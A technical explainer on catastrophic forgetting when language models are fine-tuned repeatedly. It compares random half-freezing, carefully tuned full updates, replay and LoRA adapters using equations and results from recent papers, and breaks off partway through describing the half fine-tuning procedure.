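# Freezing part of a language model's weights during repeated fine-tuning, compared with full updates and adapters

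## Why fine-tuning erodes old abilities, and three ways to limit it

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Its abilities depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually train a model more than once, starting with a general model and training it further on medical questions, a company's code, or examples of how a chat assistant should answer. Each further run tends to damage some of the model's earlier abilities. Developers can limit this damage in three ways. They can freeze some weights, which means holding them at their current values while the others train. They can update all the weights carefully. Or they can leave all the existing weights unchanged and train small attached modules called adapters.

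In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous collection of books, web pages and papers and adjust its weights to lower its loss. The loss is the average, over all tokens (words or pieces of words), of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller dataset, usually requests paired with good answers, with the same kind of loss on the answers. Continued pretraining falls between the two and uses more raw text, often from a new domain. *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, presents it as the practical substitute for pretraining again from scratch. A round is one complete fine-tuning run on one new dataset, and the base weights are the weights before that round. Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp drop in performance on old tasks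 after training on new ones. Retention is performance on the old abilities after a round, and acquisition is performance on the new task.

In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Apertus-70B-Instruct, an open model with 70 billion weights, for one pass over about 534,000 medical questions with answers written by another model. Training took three hours on 64 chips. Accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, rose from 61.9% to 71.1%, but the model's other abilities declined. Its score on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows explicit instructions, fell from 63.4% to 42.9%, and its score on a set of school science questions fell from 54.3% to 44.0%.

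Not all of that drop is lost ability. When the team had a different model write the training answers, the IFEval score was 49.7%, so about a third of the drop came from the first teacher's answer style. The damage also doesn't depend on the dataset alone, since OLMo-2-32B, another open model, kept its IFEval score after fine-tuning on the same corpus. *HyperRepair* (Tang, Wang et al., 2026) cites several analyses in which a declining score partly reflects a change in how the model uses knowledge it still has.

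Fine-tuning erodes old abilities because the same weights serve old and new tasks, but the loss covers only the new data, so nothing in the objective discourages a change that ruins an old answer. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, showed this with a tiny model of 2 million weights. They trained it to add three-digit numbers, then to reverse digits, then to sort them, then to add modulo 1000. Accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed with each new one. When they mixed in old-task examples that the model itself had generated, the forgetting disappeared. Forgetting also depends on capacity. They pretrained a 6-million-weight model on 100 billion tokens of English and Spanish, which left it little spare capacity. After that, it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, even with a penalty on forgetting.

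### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers, which are stacks of near-identical layers. Later sections discuss freezing or adapting particular parts of these models, which are named below. The sizes given are for Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model from 2023 used in much of the older work.

| Part | What it does | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Turn each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers | 131 million |
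| Query, key, value and output matrices (attention) | Move information between positions in the text | 17 million each, per layer |
| Up, gate and down matrices (feed-forward) | Transform the vector at each position separately | 45 million each, per layer |
| Output head | Turns the last vector into a score for every possible next token | 131 million |

In attention, the layer multiplies the vector at each position by the query, key and value matrices. The match between one position's query and another's key decides how much of the other's value flows across, and the output matrix maps the resulting mixture back to the original width. The feed-forward layer then computes

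$$W_{down}\,\big(\sigma(W_{gate}\,h)\odot W_{up}\,h\big)$$

where $h$ is the vector, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function and $\odot$ multiplies number by number. The up matrix widens the vector, the gate matrix produces a multiplier for each widened number, and the down matrix shrinks the result again. Some models, including most of the small ones that Marek and colleagues trained, have no gate. Small normalisation layers sit between these blocks. The feed-forward matrices hold two thirds of each layer's weights, so freezing half of the matrices need not freeze half of the weights.

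### How much an update costs the old abilities

Write $\theta$ for the base weights, $\Delta$ for the change that a round makes to them, and $L_{old}$ for the loss on the old data. For a small change, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

$$L_{old}(\theta+\Delta)\approx L_{old}(\theta)+g^\top\Delta+\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, the slope of the old loss at the base weights. $H$ is the curvature matrix (the Hessian), which records how the slope along each weight changes as any weight moves. The first-order term $g^\top\Delta$ drops out because pretraining runs for a very long time and stops near a point where the loss has flattened; had a large slope remained, pretraining would have carried on down it. What is left is the forgetting:

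$$\text{forgetting}\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta=\tfrac12\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa(\Delta)$$

where $\kappa(\Delta)$ is the curvature in the direction of the update. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, used this formula for small image networks, and Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, apply it to language models.

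The base weights lie at the bottom of a valley in the old loss, and moving them raises that loss by an amount that depends on how far they move and how steep the valley is in that direction. Suppose there are only two weights, with curvature 100 along one and 1 along the other. Moving the steep one by 0.1 raises the old loss by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5. Moving the flat one by the same amount raises it by 0.005, so the flat one would have to move ten times as far to raise the loss by 0.5.

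Experiments support both factors. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained a network on two versions of a digit-recognition task, one after the other. Its forgetting score was 1.61 when they used settings that favour wide valleys on both tasks, 4.77 when they used them only on the first, 12.45 only on the second, and 19.37 on neither. Watts and colleagues compared two ways of pretraining a 60-million-weight language model, one of which favours flat regions. When both models reached the same loss on a new programming dataset, loss on the old data had risen by 0.1 for the flatter model and 0.5 for the other. The flatter model's updates were no shorter, so the researchers attributed the smaller increase to lower curvature along the update.

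How much a model forgets depends partly on the direction of the weight update. Fine-tuning updates are not random, and *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) argues that they line up with the steep directions of the old loss. It accounts for this by multiplying the increase in the old loss from a random move by an alignment factor. Random updates would typically cause only mild forgetting, because in a space of billions of dimensions a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to the steepest one.

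One way the approximation can fail is for the weights to move too far, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that it can then be "arbitrarily bad". Watts and colleagues compared it with real fine-tuning runs. The predicted loss was close to the actual loss when the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was small. It became less accurate as the learning rate or the length of pretraining increased. The prediction was usually too high, so for these models it worked as a rough upper bound on the loss.

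The slope may also not be zero, because a model near the bottom of its overall pretraining loss need not be at the bottom for one particular ability. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore limits the argument to base models that are already locally optimal on the old task. Repeated fine-tuning almost inevitably breaks this condition, because after a first update $\Delta_1$ the slope of the original loss is roughly $H\Delta_1$. A second update $\Delta_2$ then changes that loss by roughly $\tfrac12\Delta_2^\top H\Delta_2$ plus a cross term, $\Delta_1^\top H\Delta_2$. The cross term adds to the damage when the second update moves further up the same slope, and subtracts from it when the second update partly undoes the first.

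In *Behavioral Experiments for Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting* (2021), networks learned one fixed first task and then one of 30 different second tasks. Only 12 of the 30 caused serious forgetting, and the final loss on the first task ranged from 0.063 to 1.891. The paper rightly concludes that the curvature of the first task only partly explains forgetting. This result is consistent with the formula, because $H$ was the same each time but $\Delta$ differed. It does count against the idea that a flat valley is enough to prevent forgetting.

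### Scoring a sequence of rounds

Curvature is out of reach for most practitioners, who measure task scores instead. Two summaries are standard for a sequence of tasks. Let $S_{t,i}$ be the score on task $i$ after round $t$. Hui, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HFT*, define overall performance (OP) and backward transfer (BWT) as

$$OP_t=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t}S_{t,i}\qquad BWT_t=\frac1t\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\big(S_{t,i}-S_{i,i}\big)$$

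OP is the average score over all tasks so far. BWT adds up how far each earlier task has moved since the model had just learned it, and negative values mean forgetting. Take an invented example with three tasks:

| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 80 | | |
| After round 2 | 71 | 60 | |
| After round 3 | 62 | 57 | 73 |

OP after round 3 is (62 + 57 + 73) / 3 = 64. BWT is ((62 − 80) + (57 − 60)) / 3 = −7. Other papers divide by $t-1$, because no later round could have damaged the last task, which gives −10.5 for the same table. The gap shrinks as the sequence gets longer, but it is worth checking which divisor each paper uses before comparing their results.

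BWT has to be read alongside OP, because a method that scored 45 on each task and never lost any points would have a perfect BWT of 0 but an OP of only 45. Neither score measures abilities outside the task sequence. *TRACE* (2023), the benchmark from which Hui and colleagues took both scores, has eight tasks in a fixed order, including meeting summaries, Python completion and German news simplification. When Llama 2 7B Chat was fine-tuned on all eight with every weight free to change, its OP was 48.7 and its BWT was −8.3. Its score on a separate set of school arithmetic problems fell from 26.1 to 3.5, while its score on a broad test of factual knowledge hardly changed. Hui and colleagues later ran the same baseline and got 45.7 and −10.2, so a gap of two or three points between papers means little. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also uses the benchmark, with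 Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, and calls OP overall accuracy.

### Three responses

Full fine-tuning lets every weight change and limits forgetting through careful choice of the learning rate, the mix of data and the optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). Its defenders hold that forgetting comes from poor training, and that a well-chosen full update works better than a restricted one. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026) report in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* that full fine-tuning with the optimizer used in pretraining retains more than adapters do for the same amount of new learning, provided that the comparison covers a range of learning rates.

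Partial freezing trains some of the base weights and holds the rest fixed, with a mask recording which are which. The finished model has the same structure as the original, so it needs no special software to run. The frozen weights cannot change, but they can work less well because training the other weights changes the inputs they receive. In half fine-tuning (HFT), Hui and colleagues freeze a randomly chosen half of the weight matrices in each round. Other methods choose the weights with an importance score, an estimate of how much the old abilities depend on each one.

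Adapter methods keep all the base weights fixed and train only small added modules. LoRA, the best-known kind, adds the product of two thin matrices to a fixed weight matrix. Mixture-of-experts adapters add several modules and a router that weights them for each input. Removing the added modules recovers the old model exactly, but they change its outputs while active. Tang and colleagues built their repair method because models fine-tuned with LoRA had lost general ability. Hui and colleagues object that added modules complicate deployment and further fine-tuning.

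What these have in common is regularisation. A regulariser is a penalty or constraint that limits how far the weights can move, or in which directions, whatever the new data would prefer. The plainest one adds $\lambda\|\Delta\|^2$ to the new-task loss, so that every unit of distance has a price. Hui and colleagues put freezing in the same form, with a penalty

$$\lambda\,\|(I-M)\,\Delta\|^2$$

in which $I$ is the identity matrix and $M$ is the mask, with a 1 on its diagonal for each weight that may train and a 0 for each frozen one. Only movement of the frozen weights costs anything, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit they stop moving altogether. LoRA adds no penalty, but it confines the change in each matrix to a product of thin matrices, which rules out most directions. A low learning rate over a fixed number of steps also keeps the weights close to home, and so full fine-tuning with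 care is a restricted method too, in a loose sense.

The algebra for freezing holds for any mask, so it cannot be used to choose which weights to freeze. The curvature formula is more useful for this. *PLATE* (2026) uses it to bound the worst forgetting that an update of length $\rho$ can cause when it must stay inside an allowed set of directions. The bound is half the largest curvature in that set, times $\rho^2$. Shrinking the set never raises the bound, but lowers it only if this removes the directions with the largest curvature. This comparison holds $\rho$ fixed, but a model with fewer directions available may have to move further to learn the same task.

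The practical obstacle is finding the steep directions. For a model with 7 billion weights, $H$ has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, and reliably estimating even part of it requires data from the old tasks, which the person doing the fine-tuning often does not have. Methods therefore use substitutes, such as a random choice, an importance score, or the dominant directions of the pretrained matrices.

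## The case for updating every weight

Full fine-tuning avoids the search for steep directions, because nobody has to decide which weights to protect. Every weight can change, so the new task can use the model's full capacity. The result is a single model with the original architecture, which runs on the same software and can go straight into another round of fine-tuning. The obvious objection is that the model may forget what it learned earlier, so the case for full updates depends on how far good training choices can limit forgetting.

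The capacity advantage of full fine-tuning is consistent, but its size varies a lot. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained nine Qwen3 and Llama models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, on four customer datasets. In all 72 matched comparisons, full fine-tuning reached a validation loss (the loss on held-out examples of the new task) no higher than LoRA's. LoRA still recovered a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement, but each run used only 5,000 examples. Bansal and Sanghavi (2025), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, trained OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion weights, on about 400,000 maths problems. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 1.6% to 29.5% with full fine-tuning, but only to 20.2% with LoRA. That fits a finding by Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA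 Learns Less and Forgets Less*, that full updates have a far higher rank than typical adapters allow.

### The learning rate as a control on forgetting

In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) fine-tuned four open models of a billion weights each on assistant conversations, using a range of learning rates. At equal training loss, the runs with higher learning rates scored lower on six tests of general ability.

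Their explanation comes from measuring, at single training steps, how much the new-task loss fell and how far the model's internal representations rotated away from those of the base model. The rotation grew roughly in proportion to the step size, but each further increase in step size reduced the loss by less. As an invented example, suppose a step of size $\alpha$ rotates the representations by $\alpha$ units and cuts the loss by $\alpha-\alpha^2/4$. A step of size 1 then rotates them by 1.33 units per unit of loss reduction, and a step of size 0.1 by only 1.03. Many small steps therefore reach the same loss with less drift.

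Rofin and colleagues recommend using the smallest learning rate that doesn't hurt performance on the new task. They deliberately compared runs by training loss, so their results don't show how small the rate can be before performance on unseen examples suffers.

Small steps also take longer. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned models of 6 million weights until each reached the same loss on Spanish text. Lower learning rates reduced forgetting, but below a certain rate, each halving doubled the number of steps with no further benefit.

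With a smaller learning rate, the model may just learn less unless it trains for more steps. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors. Ordinary full fine-tuning raised its accuracy on questions about them from 53.5% to 83.5%, but lowered its scores on four general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 points. A small fixed learning rate reduced that drop to 1.5 points, but accuracy on the new facts reached only 65.8%.

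Their alternative is a rate that changes during the run. They prove that the old loss can rise in one step by at most about

$$C\,\eta\,\sqrt{L_{batch}}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $L_{batch}$ is the loss on the current batch of new examples and $C$ is a constant. The square root appears because the loss limits how far the model's predictions can be from the targets, and that gap limits the size of the gradient. To hold the bound constant they set $\eta=\kappa/\sqrt{L_{batch}}$, where $\kappa$ is a number they tune. A batch with a loss of 4 gets half the rate of a batch with a loss of 1. Training therefore starts gently, when the new material is most foreign to the model, and speeds up later.

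With this schedule, Qwen3-4B reached 83.3% on the new facts, and its average on the general benchmarks rose by 0.1 points. LoRA reached 82.3% on the facts, with a drop of 7.4 points on the general benchmarks. Across two models and three tasks, the schedule reduced the summed drop on the general benchmarks from 61.9 points to 3.9. The proof covers plain gradient descent and the experiments use AdamW, so the theory motivates the schedule but doesn't guarantee that it works. The results are still strong evidence that much of the forgetting in ordinary full fine-tuning comes from its schedule.

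### Matching the pretraining optimizer

Most developers pretrain with Adam or its variant AdamW, which scale the step for each weight separately based on that weight's recent gradients. Muon, a newer optimizer, adjusts the update to each weight matrix as a whole so that it has about equal strength in every direction. Liu and colleagues asked whether the best optimizer for fine-tuning depends on which one was used in pretraining.

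Researchers pretrained two copies of a GPT-2-sized model, with about 123 million weights, on 8 billion tokens of web text, one with AdamW and the other with Muon. They then fine-tuned both on three datasets covering maths, instructions and code. For each optimizer they tried four or five learning rates, and every 200 or 300 steps they recorded the loss on the old web text and on the new task. They plotted these pairs of losses and drew a learning-forgetting frontier for each method, which shows the lowest web-text loss the method reached at each level of new-task loss, across all its settings.

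On all three tasks, fine-tuning with the same optimizer used in pretraining gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting, whichever optimizer that was. Liu and colleagues call this optimizer-model consistency. Models fine-tuned with plain gradient descent learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot much more for the same amount of learning.

They also ran LoRA at ranks from 4 to 128. The rank is the inner dimension of LoRA's two thin matrices and sets how many weights the adapter has. For every LoRA checkpoint, they found a full fine-tuning checkpoint that had forgotten less and learned at least as much. Higher ranks came closer to full fine-tuning. On the maths task, they tried five learning rates for LoRA at each rank and four for full fine-tuning, so the result doesn't come from giving full fine-tuning more attempts.

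The same ordering held for Llama 2 7B on the maths dataset. Full fine-tuning with AdamW, the optimizer used to pretrain the model, beat Muon and LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. The team could not run the other half of the test because it had no Muon-pretrained model of a suitable size.

Biderman and colleagues had reported that LoRA learns less and forgets less in a similar set-up. Liu and colleagues reproduced that result when, like Biderman's team, they kept only the learning rate that gave each method its best new-task score. At lower rates, full fine-tuning learned more than LoRA and forgot less. A later section covers how to compare methods that have learned different amounts.

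Their explanation for optimizer-model consistency starts from the curvature formula, applied to a single weight matrix. Let $\Delta W$ be the change that fine-tuning makes to the matrix, and let $x$ be the vector that enters it when the model reads old text. After replacing the curvature matrix with an approximation built from gradients, and keeping only the part that depends on the inputs, they get

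$$\text{forgetting}\;\propto\;\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W\,x\|^2$$

An update does harm, in other words, to the extent that it changes the layer's output on old inputs.

Adam-type optimizers change every weight by a roughly similar amount at each step, which limits the largest entry of $\Delta W$. Each output number can then change by at most the size of that entry times the sum of the absolute values in the input vector $x$. Liu and colleagues found that these input vectors were much sparser in the AdamW model than in the Muon model, with more of their length in a few large entries.

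If a vector of 4,096 numbers has length 1, its absolute values sum to 1 when one entry holds all the length and to 64 when all the entries are equal. The same cap on $\Delta W$ therefore allows up to 64 times as much disturbance when the inputs are dense. Muon instead limits how much $\Delta W$ can stretch any vector, and this limit doesn't depend on how the length is spread out, so it suits the denser inputs of a Muon-pretrained model.

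The theorem built on this idea needs strong simplifications. It treats the new-task loss as linear in the update and assumes that the update lines up with the old inputs about as badly as the bounds permit. It also idealises how optimizers shape the inputs, with an assumption the team calls "slightly strong". Even then, the conclusion holds only up to a constant factor, which could easily be larger than the gaps between the measured frontiers. The theorem makes the finding less surprising, but the evidence for it comes from the measured frontiers.

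There is also an independent replication. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, pretrained two models of 561 million weights, one with each optimizer, and fine-tuned both on Wikipedia text over a range of learning rates. They report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, as a fraction of the base model's, so lower is better:

| Fine-tuning method | Muon-pretrained model | Adam-pretrained model |
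|---|---|---|
| Full, with Muon | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Full, with Adam | 0.739 | 0.710 |
| LoRA, with Muon | 0.719 | 0.723 |
| LoRA, with Adam | 0.733 | 0.721 |

Full fine-tuning did better in both columns when its optimizer matched the one used in pretraining. These numbers measure acquisition, so a mismatch seems to hurt learning as well as retention. But on the Muon-pretrained model, LoRA with Adam did better than full fine-tuning with Adam, so anyone who has such a model and can't run Muon may be better off with an adapter. This situation is realistic because Muon needs whole gradient matrices, which the standard tools for large training runs split across chips.

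In a newer study, O'Neill and colleagues found that Muon reached a marginally lower validation loss than AdamW on all four of their datasets and kept more of the model's ability to follow instructions, at a learning rate about three times lower. The matching rule would have predicted the opposite, since their models come from the Qwen3 and Llama families and most open models were pretrained with Adam-type optimizers. The differences were small. Matching looks like a good default, but not one to rely on without a test.

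The rule also doesn't settle which optimizer to pretrain with. The Muon version of the GPT-2-sized model started with a lower loss on all three new tasks, but after matched fine-tuning it was clearly ahead only on instructions. It was slightly ahead on code and slightly behind on maths. Liu and colleagues suspect that Muon encourages rote memorisation. They trained models on text in which they had shuffled the tokens of about half the passages, so a model could learn those passages only by memorising them. The Muon model predicted the next token correctly in 65.0% of tests on shuffled passages, against 55.8% for AdamW, but it did slightly worse than AdamW on the intact ones.

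### Replay, with and without the old data

The most direct remedy for a loss that covers only new data is to put some old data back, which is called replay. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, ran 1,500 full fine-tuning runs on models of 41 million to 1.27 billion weights. They found that a mixture with only 1% pretraining data was enough to prevent most forgetting, at no cost to the new domain. Their fitted formula for the old loss after fine-tuning is

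$$L_{old}=L_{old}^{0}+A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}}+E$$

where $L_{old}^0$ is the old loss before fine-tuning, $D$ is the number of new tokens, $N$ is the number of weights and $p$ is the share of old data in the mix. The other letters are constants fitted for each domain. In this formula, adding old data has the same effect as making the model bigger. For scientific papers $B$ is 544 and $\alpha$ is 0.74, so a 1% share acts like a model 6.4 times the size and divides the middle term by about 4. For a dataset of generated maths problems, which is further from ordinary web text, $B$ is 9,135 and the same 1% divides the term by about 28.

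Replay can also help with the new task. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that mixing in generic data was equivalent to having 1.87 times as much target data for instruction following, 1.49 times as much for maths and 1.09 times as much for code.

Most developers don't publish their pretraining data, however, so people who fine-tune open models usually have none to replay. They can instead generate text resembling it by freezing a copy of the base model and prompting it with only the token that marks the start of a text. When Marek and colleagues did this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it produced text such as the title of a clinical trial, a retelling of Cinderella and the opening lines of a Python program, even though later training had turned the model into a chat assistant.

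Training on these samples penalises drift away from the base model. The usual measure of drift between the base model's distribution $p_{\theta^*}$ and the new model's $p_\theta$ is the KL divergence:

$$KL(p_{\theta^*}\|p_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\theta^*}}[\log p_{\theta^*}(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\theta^*}}[\log p_\theta(x)]$$

The KL divergence from the base model to the fine-tuned model equals the ordinary pretraining loss on text the base model wrote, minus the base model's entropy, which fine-tuning can't change. Training on that text with the ordinary loss therefore reduces the divergence, on average. Comparing the two models' full probability distributions at each token gives less noisy gradients than using a single sampled token.

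Bansal and Sanghavi tested the simpler version in the maths experiment with OLMo-1B. The old abilities here are an average over four groups of tests of common sense, knowledge and reasoning:

| Method | Old abilities | GSM8K (new task) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.5 | 1.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 23.6 | 29.5 |
| Full, with self-generated text | 28.2 | 29.3 |
| Full, with real pretraining data | 24.7 | 15.1 |
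| Full, with a penalty on distance moved | 27.3 | 28.4 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 28.2 | 20.2 |

Adding self-generated text to the training data removed about four fifths of the forgetting and barely reduced performance on the new task. LoRA preserved as much of the model's earlier ability but learned far less of the new task. Generated text equal to a tenth of the new dataset worked nearly as well, with scores of 27.6 and 28.4.

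The weak result for real pretraining data is surprising given the finding that 1% is enough. Bansal and Sanghavi suspect that raw web text is too noisy. Another difference is that Bethune and colleagues measured loss on the pretraining text itself rather than test scores, and a model's test scores could fall somewhat even if that loss stayed about the same.

Marek and colleagues found real and self-generated replay data equally good when they compared full distributions. They pretrained a model with 205 million weights on educational web text and then fine-tuned it on maths. Both kinds of replay nearly eliminated the forgetting. In the same experiment, LoRA learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning, but I would not rely much on that result.

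Every method ran at a learning rate of 0.00001, but O'Neill and colleagues found that LoRA works best at about 0.001 across all their models, roughly 33 times the best rate for full fine-tuning.

The test on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct used about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, as the new task. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's average score on three tests of science and general knowledge. Using a KL penalty to limit changes in the model's full predicted distributions on replayed text prevented almost all of that drop, whether the text came from the model or from another developer's public pretraining data. Replaying the other developer's text with the ordinary loss caused more forgetting than no replay, probably because that loss trains the model to predict the unfamiliar text, while the KL penalty only discourages changes to its predictions.

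Replay also addresses the complaint about training time. With replayed text in each batch, Marek and colleagues could use a high learning rate and reach the target loss much sooner, while still avoiding most of the forgetting that a high rate normally causes. Generating the text also takes compute, which Bansal and Sanghavi leave out of their comparison.

### The bound set by capacity

Replay can't increase a model's storage capacity. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a transformer stores about 2 to 4 bits per weight. At that rate, the 6-million-weight model that got worse at English as it improved at Spanish holds at most 3 megabytes. It had been pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight. A model of the same size pretrained on only 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English.

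A strong KL penalty protected the old abilities of small or heavily pretrained models, but some of them then failed to reach the target Spanish loss within 100 passes over the data. Among models with equal pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less. So each level of new learning comes with a minimum amount of forgetting, and that minimum rises as the model uses up its capacity.

It's less clear how many models in real use are near that floor. Developers who want small models that are cheap to run have trained them on as many as 60,000 tokens per weight, well beyond the saturated model in the experiment. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by theory. Longer pretraining may inevitably make a model worse after fine-tuning when the old and new tasks are badly misaligned, even with regularisation.

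Rofin and colleagues instead attribute forgetting to lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, which leaves the model in a steeper valley of the loss function. In SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, forgetting jumped when its developers began to lower the rate. If forgetting depended only on the number of training tokens, it should have risen more steadily. They concede that this evidence is correlational. Both explanations can be true, since capacity may set the minimum amount of forgetting and steepness may determine how much more occurs in an ordinary run. A careful choice of settings can work around only the steepness.

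### Finding the good checkpoint

A frontier shows that a sweep contains a good checkpoint, but to pick it out, a developer needs to measure the old abilities, which the validation loss on the new task doesn't do. Developers usually rely on public benchmarks, which cover only what somebody thought to test. They could also track the model's loss on text that the base model generated before the round. This needs no old data, and a rise would be a warning. But that text resembles pretraining text, so the check could miss damage to behaviour that the model learned later. The Verilog experiment has this gap, since its three retention tests measure knowledge but not instruction following, where the medical model of Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues lost the most.

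Learning-rate sweeps also multiply the compute required. Trying four rates on that medical model would have taken 768 chip-hours instead of 192. Some of this is avoidable, because O'Neill and colleagues fitted a rule for the best learning rate on ordinary models, and it carried over to a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights with only 0.005 of added loss. But they chose that rate for acquisition, and the best rate for retention is probably lower. They also found that validation loss stops improving after about two passes over the data while instruction following keeps eroding, so stopping early is a simple precaution that doesn't require measuring retention.

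The objection that the tested models are old and small has the least complete answer. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and it is the largest model for which Liu and colleagues plotted a frontier, and they did so for only one task. Rofin and colleagues worked mostly with models of 1 to 3 billion weights, and Marek and colleagues mostly with models of fewer than 50 million. Larger models forgot less in the experiments of both Bethune and colleagues and Marek and colleagues, which is encouraging. The adaptive schedule worked on the newer Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B, but the claim that matched full fine-tuning beats LoRA on both axes still rests on the two older designs.

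## Freezing a random half of the weights

Careful full fine-tuning requires a search for good settings. Half fine-tuning (HFT) mostly replaces that search with the rule of freezing a random half of the weight matrices in each round. HFT needs no old data and no new modules. Hui and colleagues, at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and Baidu, released a paper on the method in April 2024 and published a longer version in July 2025. Most of the evidence comes from Llama 2, with shorter tests on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

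### The pilot: resetting half of a chat model

The idea came from an experiment that involved no training. Hui and colleagues took Llama 2 Chat 7B, which Meta made by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B, and reset a random half of the matrices in its layers to their Llama 2 7B values. They left the embeddings, the output head and the other half of the matrices unchanged.

They then ran nine tests. Six cover what they call general abilities: exam questions, school maths, harder reasoning puzzles, reading questions in several languages, resistance to common falsehoods, and Python coding. The other three (NaturalQuestions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) ask factual questions without giving the model any examples.

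| Model | General ability | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 34.4 | 22.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 37.6 | 5.7 |
| Chat model with half its matrices reset | 36.2 | 13.7 |

The reset recovered 8.0 points of knowledge and lost 1.4 points of general ability, which is a very good trade in points. It is less impressive in proportion, because the chat training had added only 3.2 points of general ability. The reset recovered 47% of the lost knowledge but gave up 44% of the gain in general ability, so undoing half of the change undid roughly half of each effect.

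The curvature formula suggests a control that the pilot lacks. Let $\Delta$ be the whole change made by fine-tuning and $D=\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$ the damage it does to the old loss. If a fair coin decides, for each matrix $b$, whether its change $\Delta_b$ stays or goes, the expected damage is

$$\tfrac14 D+\tfrac14\sum_b \tfrac12\,\Delta_b^\top H_{bb}\,\Delta_b$$

where $H_{bb}$ is the part of the curvature matrix that belongs to matrix $b$. Halving the change in every matrix would instead do exactly $\tfrac14D$ of damage. The extra sum is never negative at the bottom of a valley, and both operations keep about half of the first-order gain on the new task. So, to this approximation, a plain average of the two models should do at least as well as a random reset. Hui and colleagues compared three ways of choosing what to reset, but they didn't test the average.

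The factual scores also need some care because the tests use exact match, which compares the model's answer with a reference string. A chat model can lose the point for a correct answer if it puts it in a full sentence. Llama 2 Chat 7B scored 3.3 on TriviaQA against 40.2 for its base model, a drop that seems too large to come from forgetting alone. The pretrained 13B model also scored only 24.0 on TriviaQA, far below the 7B model, although it did much better on exam questions (52.2 against 41.6). The factual scores probably depend at least partly on the form of the answer.

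The pilot also contains an arithmetic error. Hui and colleagues report that the best reset picks matrices by category within each layer, which is how HFT later picks them. Their table gives a knowledge average of 12.4 for resetting whole layers instead, but the three scores behind it (11.2, 21.3 and 9.9) average 14.1. With that corrected, resetting whole layers scored slightly better on both measures, at 36.6 and 14.1. The differences are too small to matter much, but the pilot doesn't favour the category rule.

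### Earlier methods that held weights back

*Mixout* (Lee, Cho and Kang, 2019) used a similar random restraint before HFT, mainly to stop fine-tuning from failing on small datasets. At each training step, it swapped a random set of weights back to their pretrained values, so that every weight still trained but the model never relied on all the new values at once. Lee, Cho and Kang proved that, for a simplified class of loss functions, this acts at least as strongly as a penalty on squared distance from the pretrained model, with a strength proportional to $p/(1-p)$ when a share $p$ of the weights is swapped. They also ran one small retention test, in which a network learned one set of handwritten digits and then another. Accuracy on the first set fell from 99.2% to about 72% whatever the share swapped, which was still better than with ordinary dropout.

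Xu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Raise a Child in Large Language Model*, masked gradients instead of swapping weights. They tested a new random mask at every step and a fixed mask that let them train only the weights that mattered most to the new task. On four language-understanding tasks, the random mask raised the average score of BERT, a 2018 model, from 78.42 to 79.29, and the fixed mask raised it to 79.92. On RoBERTa, the random mask made almost no difference (83.90 to 83.99).

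*Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning with Diff Pruning* (2020) aimed to reduce storage. It keeps the pretrained weights fixed and learns a difference vector for each task, with a penalty on the number of non-zero entries. *How fine can fine-tuning be?* (2020) also looked for good fine-tuned models that differ from the pretrained one in few weights. HFT differs from the random versions of these methods mainly in timing. It draws one mask and keeps it for the entire round, so the frozen weights don't change during that round.

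### The procedure

For a model built like Llama 2, one round goes as follows.

1. Make every weight trainable, including any that the previous round froze.
2. Pick half of the layers at random and mark them.
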